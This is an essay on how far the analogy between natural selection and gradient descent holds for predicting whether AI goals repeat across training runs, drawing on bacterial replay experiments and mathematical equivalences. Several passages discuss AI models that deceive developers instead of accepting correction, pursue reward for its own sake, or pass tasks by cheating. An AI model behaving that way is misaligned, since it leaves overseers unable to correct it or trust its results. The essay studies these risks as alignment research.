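# Where the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent breaks down

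## What is being compared, and why does it matter for the goals of AI systems?

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated, capable things without anyone designing the parts. Natural selection changes a population because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. It produced eyes, wings and human brains. Gradient descent trains an AI model by repeatedly changing all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in the direction that most reduces its error on training data. It produced the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents.

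Engineers don't write the goals of a model trained by gradient descent into its code. A model's goal is the aim that best predicts what it does, including in situations unlike its training, and developers learn about it mostly by watching the model act. People who want to forecast the goals of future systems therefore often reason from evolution, and much of that reasoning is about whether outcomes repeat. Many writers treat the answer to whether kindness would evolve again if life on Earth started over as evidence about whether a company that retrained its model would get the same goals. Whether this inference is sound matters because developers can apply what they learn from one model to the next if goals repeat from run to run, but need to examine every model separately if they don't.

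### Natural selection, step by step

McConwell and Currie's *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* lists the usual three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligent AI, use squirrels as an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some ancestral squirrels had a slight instinct to hide nuts. Without needing to understand winter, they survived it a little more often than the rest, bred in the spring and passed the instinct on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one squirrel in ten hides nuts, that hiders leave 1.1 offspring for every one that other squirrels leave, and that offspring take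 after a parent. Hiders then make up 10.9 percent of the next generation, and about half the population after 23 generations.

Natural selection is one of four basic processes in evolution, according to Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. Mutation (a change in the genes) and recombination (the mixing of genetic material from different individuals into one offspring) create new variants. Selection and genetic drift (random change in the frequency of variants in a finite population) determine what happens to those variants. All of these processes except selection are matters of chance. Even a useful mutation can vanish because so few individuals carry it at first.

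Animals also learn, which complicates the comparison with AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a generation of animals that perform many billions of steps of learning over their lives and then die. Their learning is lost, and only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits carries over to the next generation.

### Gradient descent, step by step

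A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next word. Training starts from parameters that are mostly random numbers, so the first guesses are useless. The computer then measures the error with a quantity known as the loss. If the model gave a probability of 10 percent to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. At 20 percent it would be 1.61. Each update follows the rule

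θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the whole list of parameters, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Subtracting it moves all the parameters at once, each in its own helpful direction. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the computer repeats this calculation for billions or trillions of parameters on every new batch of text.

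This first phase, pretraining, teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, after which it can imitate all sorts of characters, pleasant and unpleasant. Developers then put it through post-training to get the behaviour they want, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The pretraining text is the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts supply the data, so a behaviour it never tries can never be scored, and early habits can affect which behaviours later training reinforces.

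### Which parts correspond

| In evolution | In training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype (an organism's genes) | Parameters | Genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns; parameters carry out the model's computation themselves |
| Reproductive success, or fitness | Low loss, or high reward | Fitness depends on rivals and surroundings; developers choose the loss and the reward |
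| Environment | Training text and tasks | Developers select these too |
| New variants from mutation and recombination | Gradient updates | Mutations arise whether or not they help; the gradient is computed from the error |
| Founding genotype | Starting parameters | Biologists can found many populations from one clone; separate training runs usually start from different random numbers |
| Replicate population | Training run | A population contains many variants at once; a run usually contains one model |

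The bottom row is the easiest to get wrong. A training run takes one model from its starting parameters to the finished system, so it corresponds to an entire population evolving through time, not to an individual organism. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another of their supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the wide variety of values among living people as a bad sign for anyone who hopes to get reliable results from a process like evolution. But living people all belong to one run of evolution, so their disagreements show how much values can vary within a single run and don't show what a second run would produce.

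*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects to the environment row. It argues that training resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild, because developers decide what text a model reads and what behaviour earns a reward. Breeders got dogs that rarely attack people by selecting for that trait. The reply concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might still do terrible things. This seems right as a correction to the analogy, but it bears more on whether developers can steer training than on whether repeating the training would give the same result, since a breeder who started again from the same wolves could get a different dog.

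### Two meanings of contingency

The debate about repeating evolution goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of early animal fossils, and replaying it from an identical start. He thought the chance was "vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence would grace the replay" (quoted in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles). Gould called this contingency. Blount and colleagues complain that he never formally defined the term and that he described the replay in two incompatible ways, sometimes restarting the tape from exactly the same point and sometimes from a slightly altered one.

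The philosopher John Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) distinguishes the two senses. In the unpredictability sense, evolution is contingent if indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments can still evolve differently. Beatty attributes the differences to random mutation and the order in which mutations happen to occur. A biologist may be able to explain each outcome afterwards, but selection alone did not guarantee it.

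The causal-dependence sense concerns how the present depends on the past. Beatty illustrates a process without this dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position doesn't show where it began. Whales, by contrast, lack legs just as fish do, but still carry small remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors. Selection started from a different anatomy in whales than in fish, and it never fully erased the difference.

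Beatty describes a version that combines the two senses, in which earlier states are necessary but not sufficient for an outcome. *Historicity in biology* (Desjardins, 2009) likewise requires both divergent outcomes and a causal link between outcome and past before a process counts as fully historical. It also separates dependence on initial conditions from dependence on the path taken afterwards. *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (Ereshefsky, 2014) explains that a person's risk of dying from radiation exposure depends largely on the initial dose, whereas in a path-dependent process later events and their order matter too. Path dependence explains how only one of twelve bacterial populations, all from the same clone, could evolve the ability to feed on citrate.

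Both senses have counterparts in training, and Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger include them in what they call path dependence in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). The counterpart of unpredictability is variation between random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, typically including the starting parameters and the order of the data, and developers can run one recipe several times with different seeds. The match is imperfect because runs with different seeds usually share only the recipe and start from different parameters. Beatty's remark about mystery still applies, however. A run repeated with the same seed and exactly the same arithmetic would give the same result, so the chance comes from whatever the recipe leaves unspecified.

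The counterpart to causal dependence is sensitivity to small changes in the training recipe. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether two laboratories that trained a language model with broadly the same approach but different details would end up with models that behave alike. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) provides limited evidence on this question. Its networks went through training in two different orders and reached about 98.5 percent accuracy either way, but they still disagreed on 2.7 percent of individual predictions.

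Every run of one training recipe might produce the same goal, while every run of a slightly different recipe produces another. A laboratory that had trained one model would then know what goal to expect from its next run of the same recipe, but a competitor working from a published description with a few details missing would not.

### Why models with equal scores can have different goals

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a finished model's behaviour to the details of its training and the course that training took. If path dependence is high, a feature that a model picks up early can do a job well enough that training never builds the alternative. They sketch a case with two mutually exclusive features, one associated with accepting human correction and the other with deceiving the developers. The model keeps whichever it acquires, so inspecting it halfway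 through training would reveal how the finished model will turn out. If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't affect the finished model, because later training replaces early structures with the same final solution in every run. Inspecting a model halfway through would then reveal little about how it will turn out, but examining somebody else's finished model would reveal a lot.

One commenter on the post thought that some machine learning training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others aren't, which seems the safer assumption. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger cited evidence on both sides, mentioned that identical setups in reinforcement learning often give very different results, and leaned slightly towards low path dependence overall.

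This matters for goals because the training score doesn't determine what a model is after. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to sort blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape earn the same perfect score, and the difference appears only when someone swaps the colours. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game where the coin always sat at the far edge of the level. The agent learned to head for the edge rather than the coin. A difference in goals would show in off-distribution behaviour, which is behaviour on inputs unlike those in training.

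For more capable systems, there are more candidate goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several, including that an AI might want a high score for its own sake or might want something that was merely correlated with high scores in training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make the same point in evolutionary terms, arguing that several quite different motivations all produce behaviour that is highly "fit" under reinforcement learning.

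This kind of ambiguity may make the outcome of training depend on chance, but it need not. In Hubinger's example, the model sorts by colour every time, which is a repeatable error if the developers wanted it to sort by shape. Finding that training converges on the same goal would therefore make that goal easier to predict, but wouldn't show that anyone wanted it.

### The inference from evolution, in both directions

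Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known argument about the goals of AI based on the contingency of evolution. Their example in *Human Values Are Contingent* is the wince that most people feel when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. They suggest that early humans and their ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each of these primates had a brain much like its neighbours', so it could predict them by imagining itself in their place. In their account, empathy arose because this imagining produced real feelings. Kindness also depended on timing, they argue, because it evolved before humans were clever enough to work out by explicit reasoning when an alliance would benefit them.

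A different history would have produced different values. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, with different levels of concern for a relative who shares half their genes and one who shares an eighth, and no general goodwill. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism played a real part in ending slavery, and doubt that every path through history would have reached the same moral ideas. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They expect worse from AI, because a model has no humanlike brain to use as a template and must learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself.

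They call the evolutionary story an oversimplified guess, and nobody can rerun primate evolution to check it. If the story is right, the argument still contains two separate claims. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* briefly asserts the first, that kindness might not appear if primates evolved again. This is contingency as unpredictability. The second claim is about causal dependence: AI systems lack the particular brain and tribal life from which kindness grew. This could be true even if evolution were perfectly repeatable. Primates might become kind in every one of a thousand replays, and a system with a different starting point could still turn out otherwise. Neither claim implies that two runs of the same training recipe would end with different goals, so a company could get the same unkind model every time.

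Other writers start from convergence, where separate histories lead to similar outcomes. In *Lessons from convergent evolution for AI alignment* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar begin with sharks and dolphins, whose ancestors looked very different but whose bodies now look much the same because water resists both in the same way. They argue that if very different lineages keep arriving at the same solution, the pressure behind it may be fundamental enough to act on AI systems too, and researchers could use it to predict what those systems will be like. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to 630 AI models, comparing their internal representations with human brain scans. However, similar representations don't imply similar goals, because two agents can represent the world in the same way and still want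 different things.

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues more directly for optimism. It claims that developers can keep selecting for the same thing, and that AIs should then mostly do what training selected them to do, to the extent that the analogy with evolution holds.

Kulveit and Hadshar attach two cautions to their proposal. The first is that every convergence depends on something earlier. Sharks and dolphins share a shape, but both are vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same water don't take that shape. The second is that a common trait is not necessarily a convergent one. Hooves are widespread because hoofed animals inherited them from a shared ancestor. The second caution is quite relevant to AI. If two chatbots built on the same pretrained model have the same goal, they may have inherited it from that model, so the match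 is weak evidence about what a separate pretraining run would produce.

### A test for each difference

So evolution can supply a precedent for either forecast, and more examples of each kind won't decide between them. It would help to know where the contingency comes from. McConwell and Currie make this point about Gould, who wanted to show that natural selection cannot account for the large-scale history of life. They argue that he needed to show more than that history could have gone differently, because natural selection can itself make outcomes depend on starting conditions and the order of events. He had to identify another process that produces contingency. They call an account that ties contingency to a particular process "source-dependent".

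An argument from evolution to AI needs an account of what makes evolution's outcomes contingent, because the contingency can carry over only if its source does. Each difference between the two processes raises three questions. Does this feature of evolution make outcomes contingent, and in which sense? Does training share the feature, or have another with the same effect? If someone overlooks the difference, will their forecast understate or overstate how repeatable AI goals are?

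The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was a source of contingency in evolution, because if it had missed, mammals would not have spread as they did and humans would not exist. Training has no close counterpart. The nearest is a hardware fault or a corrupted batch of data, and engineers can usually recover by going back to a saved copy of the model. Using the asteroid to argue that an AI's goals could easily have turned out differently therefore overstates the case. It is also possible to understate it, because training has sources of variation that wild evolution lacks. For example, a developer who dislikes the result of one run may rewrite the reward before the next.

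## How repeatable is evolution when it is run again?

Biologists now routinely run small versions of Gould's thought experiment, which he thought nobody could ever carry out. They mostly use microbes, which breed fast and survive freezing. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies, covering 17 species. Populations with the same ancestor and the same conditions usually changed in the same general direction but often differed in the details, and occasionally one population changed in a way that none of the others did.

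### Three ways to replay evolution

The most common design is the parallel replay, which 35 of the 51 studies used. Researchers start several populations from one ancestor, keep them in the same conditions and compare what evolves. Any differences must come from chance, so the design tests for contingency in Beatty's sense of unpredictability. The AI equivalent would be to train several models with the same recipe and starting parameters, changing only the order of the data.

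A parallel replay can show that one population evolved differently from the others, but not when that outcome became likely. Researchers can find out with an analytic replay if they have frozen samples from different points in the population's history. They revive organisms from each point, let them evolve again in the original conditions and count how often the unusual outcome returns. If it returns equally often from every point, the population was just lucky, but if it returns only from the later samples, something had happened by then that made it more likely. Only five of the studies did this. AI developers could do the same by restarting training from copies of a model saved partway through. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies the method to evolutionary search algorithms, which solve problems by mutating and selecting candidate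 solutions.

Historical difference experiments test whether a population's past affects how it later evolves, and 14 studies included one. (Some studies used more than one design.) Populations first acquire different histories, in the laboratory or in the wild. Researchers then move them all to one new environment and see whether they become alike. The AI equivalent would be to give several models with different pretraining the same post-training.

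### Twelve populations of one bacterium

The best-known parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. They live in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings. They freeze a sample every 500 generations. The founding strain is strictly asexual and no bacteria pass between flasks, so the populations evolve only through mutation, drift and selection (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). By 2018 they had gone through more than 65,000 generations, which would take humans over 1.5 million years.

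All 12 populations became much fitter than their ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly, and most reached very similar levels of fitness. All have larger cells and grow faster on glucose, and all lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose through similar deletions of DNA. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population while most genes acquired none, which is very unlikely unless selection favoured changes in those three.

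But the exact mutations are rarely the same, even within the same gene. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. In one population, two types of cell have coexisted since before generation 6,000. One grows better on glucose, and the other scavenges from cells that die when the glucose runs out.

For the first 15 years, this looked like good evidence that evolution repeats itself in everything but the details. Then one flask turned cloudy.

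### Growth on citrate

The broth also contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, which helps the bacteria take up iron. When oxygen is present, *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate because it doesn't make the protein that would carry citrate into the cell. In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, one population grew much denser than the other 11. The researchers suspected contamination, discarded the culture and restarted the population from a frozen sample. It grew dense again within three weeks, because the bacteria had evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

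The other 11 populations had the same unused citrate available, but none had evolved a way to eat it as of *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025). The successful population may have had an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations that the other populations lacked may have made the change possible.

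Zachary Blount ran an analytic replay to find out, and described it in American Scientist (2017). He revived clones from many points in the population's history and tested more than 40 trillion cells over most of three years. Growth on citrate evolved again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. None of the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells evolved it, nor did any of the 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. These two groups made up about two-fifths of the total, so they should have produced about seven of the 17 if every clone had had the same chance.

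Later work has mostly explained what happened. Early in the population's history, some cells began to eat glucose faster but leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar. Other cells evolved to live on the acetate. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical cycle, so the adjustments that suited one happened to suit the other. Around generation 31,000, an accidental duplication of DNA put the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Growth on citrate was weak at first, and ordinary selection then improved it. There were three kinds of acetate mutation. Some of the other populations had one or both of the first two, but none had all three, and without the third the first citrate eaters would have been sick.

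In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found that growth on citrate would have slightly benefited even the original ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful, so any rare citrate eater would have lost out to cells that had them. Those glucose mutations then made growth on citrate harmful, until the acetate mutations reversed the effect. By then the large improvements on glucose had mostly run out, so a weak citrate eater could survive long enough to improve.

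Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. According to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, without epistasis there would be no meaningful contingency, because later changes would not depend on earlier ones. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* notes that an early beneficial mutation can also put a better solution out of reach.

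Minnich and Hovde's group disputes the standard interpretation of the citrate result. They selected directly for growth on citrate, got it without waiting tens of thousands of generations, and blame the long delay on the conditions in Lenski's flasks. Blount and colleagues reply that getting these mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection. Both sides can be right about their own experiments. The replays show that the population's history mattered a lot in Lenski's conditions, and it seems to matter less under much stronger selection. So whether an outcome is contingent depends partly on how strongly the environment favours it. An AI goal that training rewards only weakly might likewise appear in one run and not the next, while a goal that developers reward directly appears every time.

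Analytic replays can also show that a surprising result was not a fluke. In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage that was clearly less fit than its rival early on still drove that rival to extinction. Replays from four early clones showed that the winning lineage had been more likely to produce large beneficial mutations.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

After 2,000 generations on glucose, the 12 populations were almost equally good at living on it. When Michael Travisano tested them on other foods, including the sugar maltose, they differed widely. According to Blount, the change in fitness varied about a hundred times as much among the populations on maltose and lactose as it did on glucose. Since all 12 came from one ancestor and lived in the same conditions, only chance could have caused these differences.

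Travisano and colleagues then ran a historical difference experiment. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations with maltose in place of glucose. The layout makes it possible to divide up the results. The final fitness of the population with number *j* among those founded by clone *i* is

w(i, j) = m + h(i) + c(i, j)

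Here m is the average over all 36 populations, and its rise above the founders' average measures adaptation. History is measured by h(i), the amount by which the average of the three populations from clone *i* differs from m. Chance is measured by c(i, j), the amount by which one population differs from its own group's average, because the three populations in a group had identical pasts.

In an invented example, two clones start with fitnesses of 0.7 and 1.1 on maltose. The first clone's descendants finish at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and the second's at 1.19, 1.21 and 1.23. Adaptation has raised the average fitness from 0.9 to about 1.2. The gap between the two groups' averages has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.01, which is less than the differences within each group. (Some of the remaining gap is due to chance, and a proper analysis allows for this.) If the groups had instead finished around 1.0 and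 1.4, both would have adapted, but the 0.4 gap due to their different histories would have remained.

The real populations behaved more like the first case. Their fitness on maltose converged rapidly despite large initial differences. These differences had built up in an ability that selection wasn't acting on, and most of them disappeared once selection began to act on it. Several later experiments also found that fitness converged, although traces of the populations' histories often remained in their genes.

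*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* reports a larger experiment that distinguished the effects of a population's strain (deep history) from those of a single added mutation (shallow history). It used four wild strains of *E. coli*, each in its original form and in three versions that each had one added beneficial mutation. Three replicates of every form in each of four environments gave 192 populations, which evolved for 2,000 generations. Both the strain and the added mutation affected how fitness evolved, but only the added mutation did so predictably.

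### What repeats and what doesn't

Across these experiments, replicate populations are most alike in fitness, less alike in their other traits and least alike in their genes. For example, 16 of 24 *E. coli* populations adapted to lactose through mutations in the same gene. The other eight adapted in other ways but became just as fit.

Some of this pattern comes from how finely one describes the results. Fitness is a single number and a genome has millions of letters, so two populations are bound to match more easily in fitness than in their genomes. The pattern still matters for the comparison with AI, because fitness corresponds to the training score, while a goal is more like a trait, at a level of detail between fitness and the genome.

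The maltose test bears more directly on goals. Populations that were nearly equal in the environment where they evolved were quite unequal elsewhere, much as models with equal scores can differ off-distribution. But the bacteria differed in what they could do, and it doesn't follow that AI models will differ as much in what they aim at.

Populations also converge less the more their histories differ. Blount and colleagues call this conclusion tentative for laboratory work, and there are exceptions. In a study of 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents, later adaptation largely erased the strains' initial differences. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the general trend by comparing more distant relatives. The researchers kept fission yeast for 10,000 generations under the same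 conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. All ten surviving populations of fission yeast became fitter, often in similar ways, most frequently by changing how they process carbon. None of the budding yeast populations had adapted that way, and the genes that changed repeatedly in one species were different from those in the other.

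The test is imperfect because budding yeast was much fitter in these conditions to begin with and is better at living without oxygen, so the two species may have faced different problems in the same lidded plate. Similarly, if two AI models differ in ability, one may be able to do a task honestly that the other can pass only by cheating, so identical training could reward different behaviour in each.

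Comparisons from nature are rougher. On each of the large Caribbean islands, anole lizards evolved into much the same set of types, including long-legged ones that run on the ground and short-legged ones that cling to twigs. Genetic evidence shows that these types mostly arose separately on each island. Day geckos also spread across a group of similar islands, in the Indian Ocean, but they evolved different types from the anoles and divided up their resources differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger.

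The usual explanation uses the fitness landscape, which maps each genotype to its reproductive success. If the landscape has one peak, every population that keeps climbing will reach it. If it has several, the starting point and the order of mutations determine which one a population climbs. This explanation is sensible but hard to use for prediction because, as Blount and colleagues acknowledge, biologists mostly learn a landscape's shape from the outcomes it is meant to explain.

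### Do motives evolve repeatedly?

This evidence doesn't concern motives. A bacterium's fitness on glucose is like a training score, and growth on citrate is more like a new capability than a new goal. The nearest thing to evidence about goals comes from animal behaviour. Biologists can't restart a mammal's evolution from a frozen sample, so they count how often a behaviour has arisen in separate lineages.

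Their best-studied case is pair bonding. A species is socially monogamous if males and females form lasting bonds and raise their young together, even if they also mate with others. *Medial amygdala ERα expression influences monogamous behaviour of male prairie voles* cites estimates that social monogamy has evolved independently at least 61 times in mammals, at least 20 of them in rodents, and six times in primates. Each time, male behaviour had to change a good deal, because male mammals usually do little to rear their offspring.

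Circumstances seem to explain at least some of these changes. Prairie voles and pine voles live where food and good territories are scarce, and they form pairs and share the care of their young. Montane and meadow voles, from the same genus, have plenty of resources and don't form pairs, and the mothers raise the young alone. *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior* concludes from such cases that social monogamy may be mostly convergent. It has evolved at least twice in deer mice, according to *Methylation studies in Peromyscus*, and *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* notes that care by both parents appears along with it. Cicconardi, McLellan and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler social behaviour in *Convergent Molecular Evolution Associated With Repeated Transitions to Gregarious Larval Behavior*, which covers a group of tropical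 butterflies whose caterpillars have repeatedly evolved to live in groups.

Some drives plausibly appear whenever conditions favour them. If two parents can raise more young than one, traits that keep the parents together, such as attachment to a mate, will tend to spread. By the same reasoning, training that consistently rewards cooperation might tend to produce AI systems with some sort of cooperative drive.

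The figure of 61 doesn't by itself show how repeatable the result is, because we would also need to know how many lineages lived in similar conditions and did not become monogamous. Blount and colleagues raise the same objection to lists of convergent traits in general. The number of such lineages may be large, since *What's in a Moment* puts monogamy at only 4 to 5 percent of mammals, compared with about 90 percent of birds. Much of that gap probably comes from an old difference in anatomy. A male bird can feed chicks, but a male mammal can't carry a pregnancy or produce milk, so he has less to gain by staying.

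All mammals inherited the same basic brain, so the 61 origins also didn't start from scratch. Pair bonding seems to rely on some of the same brain regions in different species, even if those regions interact in different ways. Selection may have adjusted existing mechanisms, and part of the similarity may be inherited, as with chatbots built on one pretrained model. It isn't clear how far the shared mechanisms extend. Nowicki, Pratchett and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Gene expression correlates of social evolution in coral reef butterflyfishes* that little was known outside rodents about what happens in the brain when social behaviour varies.

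Behaviours can also recur without much shared genetics. *Avian phenotypic convergence is subject to low genetic constraints* examined birds from separate lineages that had become nocturnal, taken up foot-propelled diving or become birds of prey. Using strict criteria, it linked only 24, 13 and 6 genes to these three cases, respectively. This gives some support to the expectation that behaviour will converge in AI systems that are built differently inside, although hunting at night is a way of getting food and not obviously a motive.

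More seriously, the same behaviour can come from different motives. One animal may stay with its mate for company, and another to keep rivals away. Both count as monogamous, and an observer might see the difference only in unusual situations, such as when no rivals are around. We can't tell these motives apart by counting how often monogamy evolved. Birds, bats and insects all evolved flight with quite different wings, and social animals might similarly have evolved different feelings that keep parents together.

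Domestication is a useful comparison because people did the selecting, as they do in AI. Breeders have produced tame animals from wolves, wild boar and jungle fowl, so tameness doesn't depend on one starting species. But dogs seek out human company, while hens mostly tolerate it. Both count as tame because the word describes behavior that breeders could see and wanted.

On balance, the evidence suggests that evolution converges on broad drives, such as a tendency to stay with a mate where two parents are better than one. It doesn't show whether evolution also converges on the particular motive behind the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about human kindness concerns a particular motive, so the repeated evolution of pair bonding doesn't refute it, and a single population of citrate-eating bacteria gives it little support.

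### Different organisms, different conditions

The controlled experiments and the evidence on motives come from very different kinds of evolution. Most of the experiments used asexual microbes in constant conditions, whereas voles and primates reproduce sexually and live where food, predators and neighbours keep changing. If evolution turns out to be more or less repeatable in bacteria than in mammals, it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible. Experiments in the wild help a little. Guppies evolve slower life histories without predators, and lizards restricted to narrow perches evolve shorter legs, both quite repeatably. But there are few such experiments, and their populations often start with many of the same genetic variants.

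Experiments on laboratory fruit flies can separate the two differences, because the flies reproduce sexually but live in constant conditions. In *Beyond Fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied flies that had bred for hundreds of generations either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle. They switched ten populations from each schedule to the other. After about 143 generations of early breeding or 51 of late breeding, the switched flies had much the same death rate at each age as flies that had always been on that schedule.

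Their genes converged too. The team tracked about 1.4 million variable positions in the DNA. At around 600,000 of them, variant frequencies changed differently under the two schedules but similarly among replicate populations on the same schedule. By the end, the team found no position at which the switched populations differed reliably from the long-established ones. In Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, even populations of equal fitness have different sets of mutations.

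The likely reason is where the variation came from. Each fly population numbers only about a thousand, too few for useful new mutations to matter much, but all of them inherited the same stock of variants from a shared ancestral population. Selection for early breeding had made many of these variants very rare without removing them. When the team sequenced one early-breeding population more deeply, they found rare variants at about 24,000 positions that had looked uniform. Every replicate could therefore respond to the new schedule by making the same old variants common again. Bacteria founded from a single clone have no such stock and depend on whatever new mutations arise in each flask. This is partly why their genetic changes are less repeatable, and there is no reason to assume that the same holds for gradient descent, which doesn't rely on random mutation.

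## Under what conditions are the two processes mathematically the same?

Random mutation can imitate gradient descent, even though gradient descent doesn't need it. If a network changes through tiny random mutations that survive according to their effect on the loss, it will on average move in the same direction as it would under gradient descent. This is probably the best reason for using evolution to forecast AI training.

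### Mutating a single network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the result for a very simple procedure. It starts from a network with parameters θ and loss L(θ) and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small random number for every parameter, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it.
2. Measure the change in the loss, ΔL.
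3. Keep the new parameters if the loss hasn't risen. If it has, keep them with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise restore the old ones.

The number β sets how strict selection is. At zero every mutation survives, and at infinity no harmful one does.

The procedure works because each mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite. Suppose a network has one parameter, the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in that parameter, β is 10, and mutations are either +0.01 or −0.01. The downward mutation always survives. The upward one raises the loss by 0.02, so it survives with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The average change is 0.5 × (−0.01) + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.01, or about −0.0009. On a steeper slope, fewer upward mutations would survive and the average move would be larger, even though the procedure never calculates the slope.

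As mutations shrink, the average change per step approaches

−(βσ²/2) ∇L(θ)

which is the gradient descent rule with a step size of βσ²/2. (It gives −0.001 in the example.) With infinite β the average step still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. One network is enough, and its architecture doesn't matter.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this at infinite β by training small networks to reproduce a sine curve. In a network with 90 parameters, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed that path closely. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The two methods no longer matched once mutations were large enough.

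### What the proof leaves out of biology

The proof needs the same parameters to have the same loss every time. It also needs mutations so small that the loss is close to a straight slope across any one of them. A version closer to natural selection replaces the acceptance rule with competition: a parent divides into two mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. The average step follows the fitness gradient under six conditions:

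1. Each genome has a fixed fitness, whatever its rivals and surroundings are.
2. A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the list never changes length.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population never exceeds two individuals.
6. Organisms don't recombine their genes.

The last two conditions can be dropped if genes eventually mix through the whole population, so that each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out. No real species meets every condition, but some violations matter more than others. If mutations favour certain directions, evolution still climbs, but along a skewed version of the gradient. The violation is more serious when fitness depends on what rivals are doing, because there is then no fixed slope to climb.

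Grimmer (2026), who likes the analogy, objects in *Direct From Darwin* that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature, and that no evolutionary biologist should model genetic drift as heat. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, avoids this problem by starting from a population genetics model. It reaches a similar equivalence with stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random batch of data at each step.

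Grimmer derives a family of training algorithms from an asexual population with continuous genotypes, blind mutation and fitness that doesn't depend on rivals. Stochastic gradient descent belongs to this family. Its average step matches that of evolution, but its randomness differs, so it simulates evolution faithfully only after someone adds a specific kind of noise to represent drift.

### Estimating a gradient from random trials

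Evolution strategies compare many mutations before taking each step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and researchers have since tried them on language models. Each round makes n copies of the current parameters, adds a random perturbation σε to each copy, records its score F, and then updates the original:

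θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

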